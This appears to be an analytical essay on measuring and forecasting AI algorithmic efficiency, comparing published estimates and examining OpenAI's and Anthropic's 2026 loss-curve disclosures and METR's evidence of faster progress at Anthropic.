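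Byrnes checks his view against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a roughly 600-fold drop. He suggests that the drop might combine 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from core methods, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from data. These are guesses, but excluding the hardware gain leaves about 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, the same rate as in Patel and Han's experiment.

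Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and he raised his estimate for core methods after readers listed techniques he had left out. One commenter argued that reinforcement learning does save compute, because a small model trained with it can match a larger one trained without it. That seems right for forecasting capability, but it doesn't support the eight-month figure, which covers only pretraining loss.

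### Rates based on test scores

In their 2025 paper on the capability index, Ho and colleagues estimated efficiency from test scores, using their equation C = k log F + b, where C is capability, F is compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, the effect of compute on capability, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since each family shares a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

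Small changes in k change the estimate a lot because k is in the exponent. The Llama 2 family's k of 0.20 gives an estimate of 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 gives 20-fold. The full range is 1- to 50-fold. Following the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable models, raises the central estimate to 9-fold.

The highest estimates measure catch-up progress. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, scored models from 2023 to 2025 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of score levels, he selected every model that reached the level with less compute than any earlier model had. He fitted a line to the logarithm of these models' compute against their release dates. The slope gives the rate at which the compute needed to reach that level fell.

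The median slope was 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the levels he trusted most was 57-fold. Slopes for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. The highest came from a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, using a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less, and nobody thinks algorithms improved that much in a week. Excluding Grok 3 and another model that critics considered inefficient lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold.

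Comparing two models from the Chinese company Alibaba provides a simpler check. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B after 7.5 months with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction a year. However, the newer model reasoned at length before answering, so it saved training compute partly by using more compute to answer. When Scher compared the two without the later training stages, their scores were very close.

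Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers can learn from earlier models. In distillation, a small model trains on the outputs of a larger one, and the usual compute figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the compute. Scher includes distilled models because anyone trying to catch up can use them. Ho and colleagues exclude those they can identify because they want to measure what a developer gains without a better model to copy.

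Scher's overall estimate for catch-up is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. A critic in the comments objected that newer models are better tuned to benchmarks and may have seen the questions during training. Yet for the following year, Scher forecast a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to reach one score, and the critic forecast a fall of about 13-fold.

### Where the estimates really disagree

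The table gives central estimates of the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach the same result. Some are converted from the sources' multi-year totals.

| Estimate | Period | What it holds fixed | Reduction per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 study | 2012–2023 | Loss on standard texts | 2.8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large scale | 2012–2023 | Loss, at the compute typical of 2023 | 2.1-fold |
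| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 2012–2023 | Loss, at 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.3-fold |
| Byrnes, core methods after the Transformer | 2018–2026 | Data, hardware and engineering | 1.3-fold |
| NanoGPT speedrun | 2019–2026 | Loss, dataset and approximate model size | 1.6-fold |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Scores on easy tests, at about 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.9-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 paper | To 2025 | Capability index score | 6-fold |
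| Scher | 2023–2025 | Artificial Analysis score, by any means including distillation | 16- to 57-fold |

Much of the spread comes from measuring different things. The estimates based on small models are all below 2-fold, even though they use different kinds of evidence. The 6-fold figure includes some gains from better data and later training stages, which loss on old texts doesn't measure. Scher's estimate also includes the benefit of copying.

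Byrnes mentions a separate finding that better algorithms cut the cost of running models about 3-fold a year. This doesn't confirm the 2024 study, despite the similar rate, because that study is about training models, not using them.

The 2024 study and Gundlach and colleagues disagree about whether efficiency at large scales rises with time or with compute. They examine the same quantity over the same years, but their explanations lead to different forecasts. The 2024 study's data are also disputed, and could support a much lower rate of improvement if Whitfill is right about selection. Byrnes and Amodei disagree about how large the gains are inside leading companies, which is hard to resolve because those companies use unpublished methods.

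Reinforcement learning and other later training stages add more uncertainty, because developers publish little about the compute they use for them. The Epoch AI essay lists one estimate that early reasoning models gained the equivalent of about 10 times more pretraining compute on some tests, and an informal figure from Anthropic of 3-fold a year for later training. Anson Ho's overall guess is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and that wide interval seems justified. For pretraining alone, the evidence favours a rate nearer 2- or 3-fold at large scales, though better data may add to it.

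### When compute growth slows

A forecaster who multiplies compute growth by a constant algorithmic rate will do well for as long as compute keeps growing at its old pace. Suppose that compute grows 4-fold a year, that a scale-dependent improvement has a γ of 0.35, and that new scale-independent methods add 1.3-fold a year, the rate Byrnes suggests. The measured algorithmic gain is

4^0.35 × 1.3 = 2.1-fold a year

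If compute growth slows, part of this gain disappears. The table compares a forecast that keeps the 2.1 constant with what would happen to effective compute over five years, measured against the older method.

| Yearly growth in compute | Actual algorithmic gain per year | Constant-rate forecast after five years | Actual result after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2.1-fold | 43,000-fold | 43,000-fold |
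| 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 320-fold | 57-fold |
| None | 1.3-fold | 42-fold | 3.7-fold |

The forecaster has allowed for the slowdown in compute, but the forecast is still 11 times too high when growth stops. The forecaster could not have seen this error coming from the earlier data, because compute and time rose together. Forethought makes a similar calculation from the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. It finds that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew historically, but would have doubled about every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of that slower gain came from the one-time switch to the Transformer.

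*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, but only while A is below T. Once A reaches T, capability stalls at T², and better algorithms add nothing until compute grows. This matters for predictions that AI systems will rapidly improve their own algorithms, because even a very productive automated researcher would have to wait for more chips to make AI systems more capable.

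A slowdown might not be so severe. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large scales because compute was growing. If compute were fixed, they might look for other kinds of improvement. In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho notes that capabilities rose during 2025 without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale dependence does. If he is right, the example's 1.3-fold figure is too low for recent years, and the constant-rate forecast would miss by less.

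### The experiment that would settle it

The most useful measurement would extend Patel and Han's grid to much larger training runs. Researchers would take model recipes and datasets from several years, train every combination at several scales up to at least 10²² FLOP, and tune each one with equal care. They would record loss and test scores. Because the researchers would assign the compute themselves, Whitfill's selection problem would not arise.

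If efficiency gains depend on scale, the curves for old and new methods should separate as compute grows instead of staying parallel. For LSTMs and Transformers, the gap should widen about 2.2-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. Comparing recent recipes matters more for forecasts, since nobody still trains leading language models as LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues found almost no separation among Transformer recipes up to 2023. If recipes from 2023 and 2026 do separate at large scales, gains from newer methods also depend on compute growth, and a forecast that slows compute growth should slow algorithmic progress too. The same grid would show whether the 12-fold gain from data shrinks in larger models.

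Running 25 combinations at 10²² FLOP each would cost about half a million dollars, which is a lot for a university but little for a large developer. An H100 chip performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in large runs, so each combination would take about 7,000 chip-hours. The estimate assumes $3 per chip-hour, about the rate for nanochat's training. Careful tuning could multiply the total several times, and LSTMs would cost more because they run inefficiently on modern chips.

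Even then, the largest commercial training runs, at more than 10²⁶ FLOP, would use at least 10,000 times as much compute as the experiment. Reinforcement learning would need a separate study that counts the compute spent on it. Leading developers probably have some of the evidence already, since they have good reason to test a method at several scales before using it in a large training run.

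## How much progress outsiders cannot see

Leading developers test their methods at scales that no university can afford, and they publish few of the results. Outside forecasters work from released models, prices and guesses about training runs, so their estimates of progress can be too low or too high. They can also see a break in the trend when the pace of progress inside the companies hasn't changed.

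### What developers keep back

Unpublished methods are the simplest case of progress that outsiders cannot see. Suppose algorithmic efficiency inside leading companies rises 10-fold a year, but outsiders who study open models infer a 3-fold rise. After two years, the true gain is 100-fold and the outsiders' estimate is 9-fold, too low by a factor of about 11. After three years, it is too low by a factor of about 37.

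Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of efficiency gains as high as 10-fold a year and guesses how a company would calculate such a figure. In his invented example, a company trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. The scaling curve for its 2025 methods implies that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of about 3-fold. If it tested the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 methods might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match them, a gain of 2.5-fold. The second figure is lower because some improvements help more at larger scale. The gap is small over one year but can become large over several years as compute grows, so a rumoured yearly rate and an outsider's long-run estimate may measure different things.

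Unreleased models cause a delay. If every model reaches the public six months after the developer has it working, outsiders underestimate the current level but get the growth rate right. A changing delay distorts the rate as well:

apparent rate = true rate × (1 − yearly change in the delay)

If the delay shrinks from six months to three over a year, the public sees 15 months of progress in 12, and progress looks 25% faster than it is. If the delay grows from three months to six, progress looks 25% slower.

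Undisclosed compute makes outsiders overestimate algorithmic progress, which is the opposite of the error that unpublished methods cause. Suppose a company's effective compute grows 12-fold a year because training compute grows 4-fold and efficiency grows 3-fold. Outsiders who think training compute only doubled will conclude that efficiency rose 6-fold. After two years, they will attribute a 36-fold gain to algorithms instead of 9-fold. Their forecast of effective compute will still be correct, since both pairs of factors multiply to 12. The mistake becomes visible only if the supply of chips stops growing, because they will then expect effective compute to grow 6-fold a year from algorithms alone, when it actually grows 3-fold.

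Outsiders can also assume too much compute. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that people often overestimate how much the company uses. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Someone who assumed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a model that used 3 × 10²⁵ would underestimate the efficiency of Anthropic's methods tenfold. But those totals cover single training runs and leave out the compute that developers use for experiments and for generating synthetic training data, so a low total doesn't mean that developing the model took little compute.

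When a company doesn't disclose its training data, outside forecasters have to estimate the number of tokens. They often calculate training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, so a threefold error in tokens becomes a threefold error in compute. They also can't tell whether a higher score came from a better method or from buying expert-written examples, which the company can do only once.

### When held-back gains arrive together

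A developer can also improve its methods for years without releasing a model that uses them, perhaps because its large training runs keep failing. In the table, efficiency inside the company triples every year, but the released models do not benefit until year 3.

| Year | Efficiency inside the company | Efficiency of released models | Yearly gain outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | |
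| 1 | 3 | 1 | None |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | None |
| 3 | 27 | 27 | 27-fold |
| 4 | 81 | 81 | 3-fold |

At the end of year 3, an outsider sees two flat years followed by a 27-fold gain. Extending the latest rate gives 729 for year 4, which is nine times too high. Under the AI Impacts rule, a standstill followed by a return to the trend doesn't count as a jump, but the outsider needs data from before the standstill to apply that rule.

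### Secret cryptography

In the 1970s, academic cryptographers also rediscovered methods that a government agency had kept secret. In public-key cryptography, a person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret the key that decrypts it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT devised RSA, a practical version, in 1977. James Ellis at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had reached the basic idea by 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks had worked out essentially the RSA method in 1973. GCHQ did not reveal this until 1997.

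IBM had a longer lead in another part of the field. Differential cryptanalysis attacks a cipher by encrypting pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studying how the results differ. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique around 1990. The IBM team that designed DES, the cipher that became the US government standard, knew the technique by 1974 and kept it secret after discussions with the National Security Agency. Don Coppersmith, a member of the team, confirmed this in 1994.

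Biham and Shamir found that DES resisted their attack unusually well, and that small changes to its internal tables made it much weaker. This gave outsiders a clue that the designers had known about the attack. The prices, speed and test scores of AI products give similar clues. Unlike GCHQ, AI companies also need customers, so they are unlikely to hide an ability for 16 years. They can hide a method more easily, because they can sell a model without revealing how they trained it.

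### OpenAI's loss record

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Outsiders had previously had to guess at these figures. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released them to support a proposal for shared limits based on loss, and he acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

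OpenAI tested all 13 models in the record on the same held-out data from its own codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Public text is a poor test because a model may have seen it during training. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among that model's developers, quotes them as calling the private codebase the best held-out test they have.

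The calculation uses natural logarithms (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*), so a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37% (a geometric average), and a loss of 0.761 means about 47%. The table gives some of the values. Its last column is the model's score on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as 机器之心 reports.

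| Model | Year | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | 2026 | 0.732 | |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with lower loss. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 in early 2026, but did not return to about GPT-4.5's level until GPT-5.5. The models after that had much lower loss.

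Pachocki says that major new abilities in mathematics and hacking appeared at losses below 0.8, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). OpenAI had been testing its models on open mathematical problems for more than a year when, at about 0.76, solutions began to arrive one after another. He expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. Yudkowsky replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, a similar argument to the one he had made about GPT-3.

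### A sevenfold change of slope

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the record, leaving out the unreleased model, and estimated from the data where the lines met. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times faster. The ratio is uncertain because the fit includes so few models after the break, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10.

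At 0.156 a year, loss falls by 0.117 in nine months. That would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

Scaling laws predict the opposite pattern. In the power law for loss, L − E = a / C^s, C can also stand for effective compute. If C multiplies by the same factor every year, the gap between the loss L and its floor E shrinks by the same percentage every year. That percentage applies to a smaller gap each time, so L should fall by less each year. For L to fall seven times faster, the logarithm of effective compute must grow somewhat more than seven times faster, because the gap has narrowed.

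The implied growth in effective compute depends on how fast it was growing before. If it had been growing 3-fold a year, it would now have to grow 3^7.1, or more than 2,000-fold, a year, which is hard to believe. If OpenAI's base models had been gaining only 1.3-fold a year, the new rate would be about 6-fold, which is fast but not strange. The ratio is large partly because loss fell so slowly in the earlier years, so an explanation of the break has to cover those years as well as 2026. A new method with a larger s could also make loss fall faster without such extreme growth in compute.

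OpenAI may have learned more during the slow years than the slow pace suggests. GPT-4o cost customers much less to use than GPT-4 did, which suggests a smaller model. Matching GPT-4's loss with a smaller model is progress, but a chart of loss against time doesn't show it.

The chart's dates could also distort the slope, because it plots released models at their release dates rather than when pretraining ended. If OpenAI cut the time between the two by three months during 2026, 12 months of pretraining progress would appear in nine months of releases, making the slope a third too steep. That error would be much too small to produce a sevenfold change.

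### Why loss began to fall faster

One explanation is that AI systems now help with pretraining research. 虎嗅网 reports that one researcher who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra credited a key insight to discussions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Another said an idea for an algorithm worked only after Codex suggested a change. These accounts are plausible, but they don't show how much slower the work would have been without Codex.

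The timing makes it less likely that AI help caused the first part of the fall. Outsiders estimate that large training runs take three to four months, so by late 2025 OpenAI had probably settled the methods for a model released in early 2026. Even in March 2026, OpenAI's agents could finish only 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. AI help is more likely to have mattered for the models later in the year. Pachocki thinks a sudden wave of advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could come as soon as 2027, so he doesn't seem to think it has already happened.

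gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simpler explanation and criticizes METR for leaving it out. It is widely believed that OpenAI spent about two years failing to scale up pretraining. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with large runs, applied methods that people had developed in the meantime, and then used chips it had already accumulated for one or more still larger runs. gw estimates that five to six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for one large run or two overlapping ones. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat.

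This account fits the slow years as well as the fall, and it dates the break to the right month. But it relies on an executive's description of his own product and on a common belief about failed runs, which OpenAI could confirm or correct.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the chart's shape may be an artefact of measurement, because newer models train on more code and so might improve faster on a test made of code than they do in general. Ivanov checked this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* by measuring the loss of the base models behind 19 open reasoning models on web text, code and miscellaneous data. The three losses correlated strongly, and his results hardly changed with the type of text. This is evidence against Ord's objection, although OpenAI may have shifted its training data towards code more than the developers of open models did.

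The break could also be partly an artefact of a change in tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4o used a new one and that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, an equally good model's loss per token would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a real improvement, and progress in the slow years would have been faster than it appears. This could shrink the break, but it wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

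OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out set is small. All the models were tested on the same code, so unusually easy or hard passages affect them all and partly cancel out in comparisons. A worse problem is that OpenAI's researchers have long used loss on this codebase as a guide, so they would be more likely to keep methods that happen to suit it. The chart would then overstate how well those methods work elsewhere. If OpenAI's own models wrote some of the test code, it might also be unusually easy for newer models to predict.

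An artefact probably explains some of the change in slope but seems unlikely to explain most of it, because the models with the lowest losses also did things earlier ones could not. A backlog of delayed gains best explains the start of the fall, and AI assistance may have added to the fall later. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If OpenAI was mostly catching up, its long-run rate is closer to the average since GPT-3.5, about 0.057 a year, than to the rate since February. The table starts from the unreleased model's loss of 0.732 in November 2026.

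| Rate used | Fall per year | Loss in November 2027 | Reaches 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 0.58 | February 2027 |
| Average since GPT-3.5 | 0.057 | 0.68 | Mid-2027 |
| Before February 2026 | 0.022 | 0.71 | Spring 2028 |

A loss still above 0.70 in mid-2027 would support the backlog explanation. If the loss fell to near 0.6 by the end of 2027, that would be hard to explain without a lasting change in the rate of progress.

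### Anthropic's curve

On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki's loss curve by releasing Anthropic's own in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus had 0.295 a year later. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had 0.279, which suggests they shared a base model or something close to one. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had reached 0.250. The values 机器之心 lists show a milder change in 2026 than the sharp downward turn it describes. Loss fell by about 0.020 a year between March 2023 and April 2026. From April to November, it fell at a rate of 0.022 a year among released models, or 0.043 if the best unreleased model is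 the end point. The rate therefore at most about doubled, rather than increasing sevenfold.

The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic counts against AI assistance as the main cause of OpenAI's break. Anthropic also relies heavily on AI in its research, so if AI assistance had produced a sevenfold effect at OpenAI, it should have produced more than a doubling at Anthropic. A history of failed training runs could explain the difference, since it may be specific to OpenAI. The comparison is rough because a given improvement might lower loss more on one company's data than on the other's.

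Anthropic also revealed three unreleased models, which provide a rare measure of how far its public models lag behind its internal ones. The table compares each with the best model Anthropic had released by that month.

| Month in 2026 | Released model | Loss | Index score | Unreleased model's loss | Unreleased model's index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
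| September | Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The unreleased August model had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November, so the public was about three months behind in pretraining. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a three-month delay means the best internal model's horizon is about 1.8 times as long as the best public model's. Relying on public models therefore causes a large error in estimates of what AI can do today, but a small one in forecasts several years ahead.

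Internal models' lead over released models stayed at 0.010 to 0.012 in loss but grew from 1.2 points to 6.9 in index score. Over those three months, the best released score rose by 4.8 points and the best internal score by 10.5, so someone with access only to public models would have seen less than half of the gain. Three pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, and a single strong release could close most of the gap.

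### Equal losses, unequal abilities

Even a complete record of loss would miss much of the progress. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Ranking models by loss would put GPT-4.5 well ahead of o3, although GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower. The same effect appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's models, where the three Sonnet models with a loss of 0.279 scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

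Ivanov estimated how much progress loss misses. Using the 19 open models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its base model's loss and its release date:

index score = p + q × loss + r × date

The terms p, q and r are constants, and r is the yearly gain among models with equal losses. He estimated r at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year in total, so about 52% of their progress (interval 35% to 75%) did not depend on lower loss. Whether the same share holds at OpenAI or Anthropic is uncertain.

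METR found that OpenAI's capability scores did not speed up in 2026 by nearly as much as improvements in its loss did. Most of OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025 did not show up in its loss, but the fall in loss in 2026 may have made the acceleration look larger than it was. Some training choices also change the measured loss without much effect on the finished model, such as how the developer reduces the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model's internal numbers) near the end of pretraining. To convert a fall in loss into a gain in ability, a forecaster needs loss and capability scores for the same models.

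### Disclosures that would settle the dispute

Raschka asks for OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of time. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the earlier ones, larger training runs caused the fall in loss, and if they lie below it, better methods or data did. OpenAI has already measured the losses and must know the compute, so it could make this chart with little work, though competitors would learn more about its efficiency.

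To test gw's account, outsiders would need OpenAI to disclose when each pretraining run began and ended, including failed runs, and when its researchers first showed in small experiments that each important method worked. If most of the methods in the 2026 models date from 2024 and 2025, the company was releasing a backlog. AI assistance becomes a much better explanation if most date from 2026 and agents proposed or corrected many of them.

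To answer Ord, OpenAI could test the same 13 models on recent web pages, books and other companies' private code. It should report loss per character instead of per token, to remove the effect of the tokenizer. A break that appears on every kind of text would be hard to dismiss as an artefact.

Davidson wants companies to publish what their newest methods achieve with the previous year's compute. This would show how much of the improvement comes from better algorithms rather than larger training runs. If companies repeated the test every year, outsiders could measure efficiency growth directly instead of inferring it. Companies could report the results as ratios without describing the methods.

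Independent evaluators could check some of this material without making it public. Both companies have agreed to give embedded evaluators access to their work, but access doesn't guarantee publication, since Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November study of the company. If an evaluator confirmed that the 2026 methods were mostly old or mostly new, that would settle much of the argument about OpenAI's break, even if the methods stayed secret.

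## Whether AI progress has left its trend

Forecasters see two possible changes of slope in capability scores, one in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and one at Anthropic from late 2025. They disagree most about whether the later change has a new cause, AI speeding up AI research, because that could keep making progress faster.

### How reasoning models learn

During reinforcement learning, a reasoning model attempts each problem several times, writing out its working, and a program marks the final answers. In one common method, the training program then compares each attempt with the average for that problem:

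advantage of attempt i = rᵢ − r̄

The reward rᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r̄ is the average reward. If the model succeeds in two of eight attempts, r̄ is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. The program makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely, in proportion to these numbers. Nobody has to write a correct solution for the model to copy. Over many rounds, the model learns habits that lead to right answers, such as checking its work.

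If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds occasionally.

Reasoning models score higher partly because they reason better and partly because they use more computing power on each answer. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and greater use of computing power at answer time all arrived within a few months, which makes their effects hard to separate. Epoch AI has tried to estimate how much extra pretraining would produce the same gain, by comparing reasoning models with the models they were built from. But even the choice of models to compare is uncertain, since o3 may be built from GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

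Such a change could cause both a jump and a steeper slope. Letting a model work through a problem before answering brings a one-off gain, and the steeper slope could come from developers using more compute for reinforcement learning. A developer that devotes 1% of its training compute to reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold without buying more chips, by raising the share to 50%. After that, the compute used for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total training compute. If this is the main cause, the steeper slope won't last indefinitely.

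### Epoch AI's test of the 2024 break

A flexible curve will always fit past data at least as well as a straight line, so in its April 2026 test Epoch AI compared curves by how well they predicted data left out of the fit. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola. Epoch AI fitted each one to the earliest models, measured its errors on models from the next six months, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process.

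Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on the capability index, the time horizon and a combined index of mathematics tests. Several smooth curves predicted almost as well. Only WeirdML showed no speed-up. These conclusions held when Epoch AI prepared the data in four different ways, for example by using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases. Because the margin was narrow, the results don't settle whether progress will be steady from now on, as the two lines imply, or accelerate further, as most of the smooth curves imply.

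A forecaster in August 2024 could not have drawn the second line, since OpenAI released its first reasoning models that September. The test is good evidence that a break happened, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted it.

The size and date of the break depend on how one fits the trend lines. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and by 14 among reasoning models. Epoch AI had earlier looked for a single change of pace and found that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, starting in April 2024. That was five months before the first reasoning models, so they seem less likely to be the cause.

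However, a jump can make a bend appear too early. If two lines have slopes a and b, and a jump of J points separates them, they cross

J / (b − a)

years before the jump. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 on the index, while the best non-reasoning model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 132.7. With a jump of about 4 points and slopes of 14 and 6, the lines cross half a year earlier, in March 2024. A method that forces the two lines to meet could therefore date the break to spring even if nothing changed until September.

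The steeper line has continued to fit the scores well. It rises 14 points a year from o1-mini's score and reaches 164.6 in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which was available by then, scored 166.

### The time horizon's doubling times

In March 2025, METR estimated the doubling time at about seven months. By the end of that year, the estimate from data since 2024 was about four months, and the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues put it at 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

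The choice of dates and curve changes these figures substantially. In late 2025, Epoch AI looked for a bend in the time-horizon data and found that progress had sped up by only 40%, starting in October 2024. That is equivalent to the doubling time falling from seven months to five, much less than the near-halving in METR's latest figure.

The newest models also have a large effect on the slope, and their horizons are the least certain. Between o3 in April 2025, at 110 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, at 12 hours, the horizon doubled about every 3.6 months. But METR's wide interval for Opus 4.6 allows a doubling time anywhere from 1.9 to 6.3 months. A line through many models is steadier than a line through two, and METR changed some of its tasks between these measurements. Even so, quoting a doubling time to a tenth of a month implies too much precision.

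Whether a model is above the trend also depends on the success rate used. Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% success but on it, or slightly below, at 80%.

METR's latest estimate of the doubling time, 3.6 months, is no shorter than the 3.5 months already estimated from 2025 models alone. Time horizons are strong evidence that progress on software tasks sped up after 2024, but they show little sign of a second speedup in 2026.

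### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence for a second break comes from inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

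METR used Anthropic's own version of the capability index (AECI). Todd's best guess is that it contains more programming and agent tasks than Epoch AI's index, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The new rate is about 29 points a year, so the old one was about 15.

| Calculation | Speed-up |
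|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's range under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, with fewer internal models | About 1.7 |
| dprkay's jump at Mythos followed by a steeper line | 1.63 |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models | 1.4 |

Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a jump at Mythos and no other change, but thinks the unreleased internal models rule this out. Those models add less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. dprkay noticed that two of them have the same dates as public models and infers that they are different versions of the same pretrained models. The two models' scores differ from those of the public versions by about 1.7 points, or three weeks of progress at the new rate.

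METR gives two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 with all developers included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Anthropic may also have been behind and caught up, which would steepen its own line more than the line through the best models from any company.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. It also thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the first part, in late 2025.

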